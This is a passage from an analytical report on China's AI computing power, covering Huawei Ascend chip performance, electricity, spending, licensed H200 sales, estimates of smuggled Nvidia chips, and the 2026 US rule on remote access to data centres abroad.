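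Denain and Wu assume that even well-run training uses only 15% to 35% of a chip's rated speed. That share tends to fall as a cluster grows, because chips spend longer waiting for one another and failures interrupt the work more often. Huawei acknowledged both problems in early 2026.

A company that needs five weak chips in place of one strong chip will have five times as many interruptions during training unless its chips are more reliable. If an accelerator breaks down once every five years on average, a training run on 10,000 accelerators loses one about every 4.4 hours, and a run on 50,000 loses one every 53 minutes. Each time, the developer has to replace the faulty chip, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. Huawei promises 99.8% availability for the 4,096-chip machine, which would allow about 17 hours of downtime a year, but no customer has used one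 yet.

Software makes a larger difference. A chip needs a separate small program, or kernel, for each kind of calculation in a model, along with software that schedules the calculations and moves the data. Nvidia's software for this is called CUDA, and Huawei's, first released in 2018, is called CANN. Epoch AI gives the example of two programs for serving a model on the same Nvidia GB300 rack. At the same response speed, one produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and the other 9,228. A software gap of that size would offset most of the difference between two generations of hardware.

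Nvidia's CUDA software is ahead of Huawei's CANN mainly because leading AI companies have spent years pushing Nvidia's chips to their limits and finding the faults. Huawei is trying to attract the same kind of users. It has published CANN's source code, made CANN work with PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, and used some of the Ascend 950's limited silicon to support CUDA's programming style. Export controls help Huawei because Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to make Ascends work. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the gap faster than the specifications suggest, but still puts CANN years behind.

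### Which models have trained on Ascends?

In 2025, Huawei researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of the company's own Ascend chips at 30% of their rated speed. That is a respectable share, but Huawei's engineers had written the software and knew the hardware better than any customer could. Huawei described the model as comparable to DeepSeek's R1, though the Pangu models have not been among the leading Chinese models on the main independent rankings.

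In the best-known attempt by another company, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

Running a finished model on Ascends is much easier than training one. An operator can run many separate copies, so a breakdown stops only one of them. In training, thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, and a small numerical error can spoil the result. In 2025 Huawei published a paper on running DeepSeek R1 on CloudMatrix, which it claimed outperformed Nvidia processors. A Huawei scientist said the purpose was to build confidence in Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. The paper is evidence that Ascends can serve a strong model efficiently, but R1 had been trained on Nvidia's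 H800s.

In August 2026, Liang reported that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. DeepSeek's plan to train V5 on Ascend 950s will be a better test than Pangu, because DeepSeek has competitors to keep up with and has already abandoned Ascends once.

### Would cheap electricity help?

China has a large lead in electricity. In 2024 it generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours, compared with roughly 4,300 in the United States. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50. Patel and colleagues calculate that since 2011 China has added as much capacity as the entire American grid.

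China also has much more spare generating capacity than the United States. Its reserve margin, the capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That figure overstates the spare power available at any given hour, since solar panels produce nothing at night. The AI Index describes decades of underinvestment in the US grid as a possible bottleneck, and a large new data centre there can wait years for a connection.

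China could make up for its chips' inefficiency by running more of them, as is commonly argued, but it doesn't have enough chips. Nvidia's 72-chip rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so CloudMatrix draws about 530, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 1.5 million accelerators that Huawei is making in 2026 would use about 18 terawatt-hours a year. If Huawei matched Nvidia's output for the year with chips like the 910C, they would use about 350 terawatt-hours, or 3.5% of China's generation. China could probably supply that too, but Huawei can make only a small fraction of those chips.

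Even if a Chinese data centre paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and an American one paid 10, CloudMatrix's electricity would cost about 23% more for the same work, because it uses 2.5 times as much energy per operation. The lower price would save its owner about $230,000 a year, while the 384 chips alone cost $6.3 million at September's prices. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, so Huawei will need large improvements in efficiency to keep the energy gap from growing.

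A shortage of electricity in the United States could still help China by slowing American companies down. The 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is making in 2026 need more than 10 gigawatts, and American companies are buying many of them. But the gap in chip production is so large that even a severe power shortage would leave the United States ahead. If half of Nvidia's chips sat unused for lack of electricity, the other half would still have 13 times the computing power of Huawei's entire output.

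The balance would change if Chinese chip production grew much faster than expected. In Epoch AI's most favourable case for 2030, Huawei produces up to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. At the 910C's efficiency, those chips would need about 32 gigawatts, which China could connect more easily than the United States. Patel and colleagues said in 2025 that China had silicon constraints and no power constraints, and the shortages of 2026 support that view.

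### How much money is available?

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, an average of less than $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan's testimony to a US House committee (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

The 2026 AI Index shows an even wider gap in private investment in 2025, with $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures count mostly what investors put into AI companies and leave out much of what Alibaba, Tencent and their American rivals spend from their own revenue. Stanford's researchers warn that the measure probably understates Chinese spending because databases of private capital omit government funds.

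State money narrows the gap but does not close it. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, with robotics among its main targets. Even if the fund spent all of its money on AI in a single year, that would be about a fifth of the $650 billion that the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend in 2026.

The difference in spending currently matters less for computing power inside China than these comparisons suggest. At the prices Huawei was quoting in September, its estimated output for 2026 would cost about $28 billion, a little over half of Alibaba's three-year budget. When supply is fixed, more spending by Chinese companies mostly raises the price, as it did over the summer. Spending can increase supply only slowly, because the memory factories and chipmaking machines it pays for take years to build.

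More money would help start-ups. Chan lists limited capital alongside export controls as a reason why they have so little computing power, and a company like Moonshot has to outbid Alibaba for the same chips. More money would also help if Chinese companies could spend it on American chips, whether imported or rented abroad.

### Is Beijing aiming at the frontier?

According to Chan, Beijing puts wide adoption of AI ahead of AGI, and its "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. Chan attributes this emphasis partly to necessity, since companies without enough chips or capital have good reason to work on efficiency and adoption.

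DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, have both named AGI as their company's goal. The government also supports much of what a frontier developer would need, even if its reasons are different. Chan compares its effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the export controls. In *China is betting on spreading AI* (2026), Diana Choyleva of the consultancy Enodo Economics says China is showing that it can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely.

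With chips this scarce, though, the two aims compete. Xinhua lists internet companies, telecoms operators, banks, schools, hospitals, transport and manufacturing among the users of Huawei's systems. This fits a policy of broad use, but it spreads the chips across many organisations. If the roughly 384,000 chips in those systems all worked together at 25% of their rated speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, but no single developer has access to more than a part of them. A government that wanted the best model in the world as soon as possible would concentrate its chips in a few places, and the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia would be a step towards that.

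## How many American chips reach China through licences and smuggling?

Smuggled American chips probably supplied about a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Licensed sales could have added a similar amount in 2026, because Washington agreed to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200. But Beijing let in only a small part of what Washington allowed, and Nvidia stopped shipping the chip to China in November.

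### Chips designed around the rules

Nvidia responded to each of the first two export rules by making weaker chips for the Chinese market. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links of the A100 and H100 to make the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. By then Chinese companies had legally bought H800s, and DeepSeek later trained R1 on them.

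For the H20, introduced in 2024, Nvidia cut arithmetic performance instead. The chip's TPP is about 2,400, or 15% of an H100's, which makes it poor at pretraining. But it reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, slightly faster than an H100, so it is good at decode. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government began requiring a licence in April 2025. Those chips had the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, which implies nearly 1.5 million H20s at about $12,000 each.

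In July 2025 Washington promised to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. At the end of that month, however, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing proposals in the US Congress to build tracking into exported chips. Chinese officials later restricted H20 imports.

### The terms for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. It can do as much arithmetic per second as an H100 and nearly seven times as much as an H20, and it has faster memory than either.

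BIS put the decision into effect with its January 2026 rule. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips do not. An exporter must show that total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount American customers have received since the product's launch. It must also show that the exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers.

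Every shipment must go through an independent American laboratory, which tests a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. The Chinese buyer must screen its users, including those who connect remotely, and keep out military ones. The exporter must give BIS a list of planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. BIS can verify the tests and sales figures in the United States, but it is much less able to find out who is using a chip in a Chinese data centre, where it relies largely on the buyer's reports.

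The lighter review applies only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America first, where the government charges a 25% tariff before they go on to China.

### What Beijing let in

By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At that limit, ten companies could buy a million H200s, which would provide slightly more computing power than the chips Huawei is producing in 2026.

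But every purchase also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In mid-July a US trade official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped very few chips under the licences. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland and steered them towards Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run that many.

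By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy a limited number for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese processors for inference.

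An allotment of 10,000 chips is small by frontier standards. At 25% of their rated speed, 10,000 H200s would take about 15 months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A company with its full allowance of 100,000 could finish the run in under seven weeks.

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). H200 imports would take few sales from Huawei this year because its chips are already in short supply. But they could make Huawei's software improve more slowly by giving developers less reason to use it. Reserving H200s for training fits Feldgoise's explanation because it leaves inference to Chinese suppliers.

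Beijing's restrictions hold back Chinese developers now in return for a stronger domestic industry later, and it could lift them quickly. The H200s in Hong Kong have about two thirds of the rated computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

### Nvidia's halt and a weaker substitute

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips.

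The Hong Kong stock would be worth about $18 billion at the same price, so most of it cannot have been part of that quarter's sales. In August Nvidia reportedly still held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. If Nvidia still owns most of the chips in Hong Kong, Chinese companies now need both Nvidia and Beijing to change their policies.

Chinese companies have tried to buy the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker Nvidia workstation card that complies with the export rules but is not meant for large training clusters. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders exceeded six million, twice as many as Nvidia may be able to make for the whole world in 2027.

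One of Reuters' sources said that Nvidia's partners might receive 5% to 10% of what they had requested. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the share at 1%. Together, the two reports suggest deliveries of between 60,000 and 600,000 cards. The orders are better evidence of how short of chips Chinese companies are than of how many they will get.

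### How analysts count smuggled chips

Smugglers do not declare their shipments to customs, so analysts look for indirect evidence. Court records, company accounts and trade statistics can show chips leaving the legal market, while online listings and interviews with brokers can show chips on sale in China.

The best-known early estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Where sellers disclosed their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they only hope to obtain, and two sellers can advertise the same chips. Combining the listings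 with press reports, CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI made two estimates, one from each end, and combined them. The estimate from the Chinese market follows the method that CNAS used:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers operated in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. Both combinations are unlikely, but they show how the uncertainties compound. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. Its median estimate from this method is 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

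The other estimate starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The two largest cases make up almost 90% of that, and Epoch AI discounts both because it is unclear how many of the chips reached China. Using the midpoint of its range for each reduces the total to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the total to roughly 150,000.

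The total then depends on how much of the smuggling authorities and journalists have found. It is about 1.5 million if they have found 10%, 610,000 if they have found 25%, and 190,000 if they have found 80%. Epoch AI's full simulation produces a median of 530,000 and almost the same range. Epoch AI chose a median detection rate of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

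The table compares the results in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made the earlier estimates for 2025 and for the total.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | Zakaria: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
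| Total through 2025 | Zakaria: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. In 2025 about half were Blackwells, which no Chinese company can buy under licence. The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Zakaria built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. The range for Epoch AI's combined estimate may also be too narrow, because it averages two estimates that rely partly on the same cases and journalists, and averaging does not cancel out errors they share.

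Judging from Epoch AI's ratios, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35% of China's total at the median, with a range of 19% to 57%. The median total is almost 1.9 million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone could use at the time. Smuggling has therefore been important to Chinese developers, but it has not brought China anywhere near the American total.

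Trade statistics provide a separate check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference were all smuggled AI servers, at about the prices in the largest court case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries record where they were sent, so a Malaysian server that reaches China through a third country can appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's.

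### Supermicro, Hao Global and Megaspeed

In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The only specific figure prosecutors give for servers reaching China is $510 million worth in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch AI allows that anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

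The case against a company called Hao Global, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, ended in a plea deal. It therefore has a firmer basis than the Supermicro allegations, but the Hao Global chips make up less than 1% of the alleged total, and the largest figures have the weakest evidence.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000, most of them Blackwells, would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that between none and all of them went to China. No charges against Megaspeed are on the public record so far.

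On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, which means it will normally refuse licences to sell them American goods. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The Justice Department was still conducting a criminal investigation in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

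Commerce Department officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and American and Singaporean authorities inspected it in June 2025, according to the timeline in AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). BIS did not list the company until 17 months after the inspection. The listing can stop Megaspeed from buying more chips, but it will not recover any that have already gone to China.

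### Enforcement and chip tracking

BIS has few people to inspect data centres abroad. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region where Megaspeed alone had imported more than 100,000 chips. BIS therefore relies on other governments and on the companies that sell the chips. According to Fortune (2025), the US government asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, and Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force to tighten the rules. American authorities have no such help in China, where selling these chips is legal under Chinese law.

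Tracking the chips themselves would need fewer inspectors. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, proposed compulsory location verification for exported AI chips. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

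greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip must be within 500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in China cannot pass as one in Malaysia unless someone extracts its key.

Location checks would mostly help people notice thefts sooner. A chip that stops replying may be in China, in storage or broken, and someone still has to find out which. The checks also do nothing about a chip that stays in Malaysia and serves Chinese customers over a network. To address this, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends "know your customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to identify who is using their chips.

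Tracking could also make licensed sales harder, since Beijing has already cited the tracking proposals as a reason to distrust the H20. This drawback matters less to Americans who already oppose those sales.

### Has smuggling fallen since late 2025?

Smuggling has continued, but there is too little evidence to tell whether the volume has fallen. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. Epoch thought the disruption of several large operations might reduce the flow, and that looser American rules might reduce demand for smuggled chips. The looser rules are now less likely to have that effect, because Beijing blocked most of the licensed chips and Nvidia then stopped sending them.

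C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. These amounts are far smaller than the billions involved in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its figures show that the trade continued into 2026 but cannot be used to estimate its size.

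Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which the United States does not allow China to import. This could be evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the developers may have rented the systems abroad.

At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. The price of Huawei's 910C rose by only about a fifth between January and September, so the worldwide memory shortage is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Tighter enforcement may have reduced the supply of Nvidia chips, or demand may have grown faster than smugglers could meet it. Either way, smuggling now pays better than it did in 2025. Sellers were also offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million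 yuan each, so buyers with enough money could still get chips that Washington has never licensed for China.

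## How much computing power do Chinese firms rent abroad, and can the United States stop it?

Nobody has published a total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but foreign data centres reportedly gave at least one leading developer, Moonshot AI, the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips and were vital to training its Kimi K3 model. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a modest amount of computing power. The rule can probably stop large, open leases, but small or disguised ones will be harder to stop.

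### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

American export controls apply to the movement of goods. Until November 2026, whether a chip needed an export licence depended mainly on the country it was going to and the company receiving it. A Malaysian company could import Nvidia's best chips, install them in the state of Johor and let a developer in Beijing use them over the internet. Nobody had exported the chips to China, because they stayed in Malaysia with a Malaysian owner. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that separate bans covered military users and uses such as ballistic missiles. But as late as 6 November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that American law did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese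 customers.

For training a model, renting chips works almost as well as owning them. The developer uploads its code and data, runs the training remotely and downloads the finished parameters. At 8 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under 40 minutes. The main drawback is that the developer can suddenly lose access. The United States cannot recover a smuggled chip from China, but it can press a data centre in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia to cut off Chinese customers.

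Renting became more popular than smuggling after the United States cracked down on smugglers about a year ago, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarises reporting by the technology news site The Information.

### How much do they rent?

Malaysia is the best-documented location. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Because three companies were involved, an exporter that checked only its direct customer might never have come across Alibaba's name.

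BIS did not say how much computing power was involved when it announced the new rule, according to *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026). Malaysia's statistics are of limited help. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That would power about 13 million chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, more than twice Nvidia's entire output for 2026, so much of this capacity must be unbuilt, unused or meant for other kinds of computing. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients.

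Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS blacklisted in November along with Speedmatrix, gives a better idea of the scale. Nvidia counted about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Depending on how many are Blackwells, those chips would equal roughly 90,000 to 190,000 H100s, or 5% to 10% of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. It is unclear how many served Chinese customers, and Megaspeed was only one supplier.

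### The chips behind Kimi K3

Parekh relays a claim from The Information that Moonshot depended on foreign data centres. The claim does not include the number of chips or the share of Kimi K3's training that took place abroad. The White House has accused Moonshot of training the model on banned Nvidia chips, and *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described similar allegations in July. Both accounts could be true of the same chips, because shipping Nvidia's Blackwells to China without a licence was illegal, but a Chinese company could use them in Indonesia.

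Moonshot may also have rented restricted chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises financing documents that Bloomberg obtained for a deal signed in August. The documents describe 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang. The owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the documents no longer mentioned Moonshot. Moonshot cannot have trained Kimi K3 on these servers, because it released the model in July, before the deal was signed.

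The documents show why a Chinese developer would prefer to rent abroad. The price was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% above the going US rate.

By late July, Moonshot was seeking more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a significantly larger successor to Kimi K3, according to Chen (2026), *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. In early November, it was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which cites CNBC. Moonshot wanted the chips mainly for inference but also asked about training.

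Moonshot had also agreed to a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, but dropped it the week Washington announced the new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That sum would rent about 2,700 chips at the American rate implied by Bloomberg's comparison, about $450,000 per server. This estimate assumes eight chips per server and a lease as long as the one in Qingyang, so the real number could be quite different.

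### From a House bill to a BIS rule

Congress tried to deal with rented chips first. Representative Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the use of a controlled item over a network as well as its export. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 dealt with the narrower question of whether Chinese companies could avoid the controls by buying chips for their subsidiaries in other countries. BIS confirmed that such sales still needed a licence, even though it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed the older licence requirement.

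The guidance did not restrict leasing from a non-Chinese owner. BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operators", which could cover several kinds of company. The guidance made renting from a non-Chinese owner safer for a Chinese developer than owning chips abroad.

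### How the November rule works

The new rule still controls chip shipments, but the control now depends on who will use the chips. Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 B300s to a data centre in Germany. It must find out whether the data centre provides computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If the seller knows that the total will exceed 12 million TPP, it needs a licence. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot safely avoid asking.

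Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the requirement harder to avoid. BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule also covers later changes of use, so the German data centre could need a separate licence if it had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips but signed up a large one a year later. The rule still applies to American chips built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

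Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

The rule is stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Advanced chips going to these countries need a licence even if no Chinese company will use them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

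The threshold is low. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is only 222 chips for the B300, whose TPP is 54,000. That figure reflects the B300's very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which developers do not use for all training. In 16-bit arithmetic, 222 B300s are about as fast as 560 H100s, so the rule is somewhat tighter for newer chips.

The table compares the threshold with Moonshot's reported deals and with a frontier-scale cluster. The last column shows how long each would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 25% of its rated 16-bit speed, counting all the Blackwells as B300s.

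| Cluster | TPP (millions) | Multiple of threshold | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s (the threshold) | 12 | 1 | 17 years |
| 256 B300s (Qingyang documents) | 14 | 1.2 | 20 years |
| 2,700 Blackwells (rough estimate for Indonesia) | 146 | 12 | 1.9 years |
| 8,000 Blackwells (European talks) | 432 | 36 | 7.6 months |
| 50,000 H100s | 790 | 66 | 3 months |

A developer could not get around the rule by spreading one large training run over 66 sites, each just under the limit. The sites would have to exchange results constantly, and BIS would then count them as linked.

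### What may remain open

Small leases are still useful for serving customers, which a company can do from independent copies of a model at separate sites, and for research, a lot of which consists of experiments that need far fewer than 760 H100s. Final training runs made up less than a quarter of research spending at each of the three companies Denain and Wu studied. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on how the agency counts linked sites together.

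Chinese companies can also rent through intermediaries, which Parekh lists among the options still open to Chinese developers. The rule requires data centres and exporters to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a front company may have no ownership link to the Chinese company it rents for. To detect a front company, the data centre would have to look at what the chips are used for and who pays for them.

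The new restrictions apply to exports, re-exports and transfers of chips to data centres overseas. They do not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States, so a Chinese company could still try to rent those from American cloud companies. Relying on them for a large training run would be risky, because the American government could monitor or cut off such customers far more easily than in Johor. The exemption for American companies in the five countries removes only the licence requirement based on the country.

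BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But a company can often use the same accelerators to run a recommender and later to train a language model. The exemption could help Alibaba and ByteDance, which run huge shopping and video services, more than Moonshot, which has no comparable business.

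Data centres abroad could install Chinese chips instead, but Huawei is already limiting foreign shipments because it cannot meet demand at home.

### Enforcement, legal authority and the cost to Malaysia

BIS has few inspectors in the region and will have to rely on data centres to check their own customers. Data centres that don't expect to need more American chips also have less reason to fear future export restrictions. But large data centres are hard to hide, and most will want to buy the next generation of chips. Moonshot's quick withdrawal from Indonesia suggests that the threat of restrictions works on companies that negotiate openly, but it is weak evidence about companies that use fronts.

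BIS also wants foreign governments to help, and has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status under American export rules. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply but said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the rules on serving third parties. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips, but this is little guide to how much renting takes place, because rented chips stay in the country. The government had already said it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could give inspectors access that American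 officials lack.

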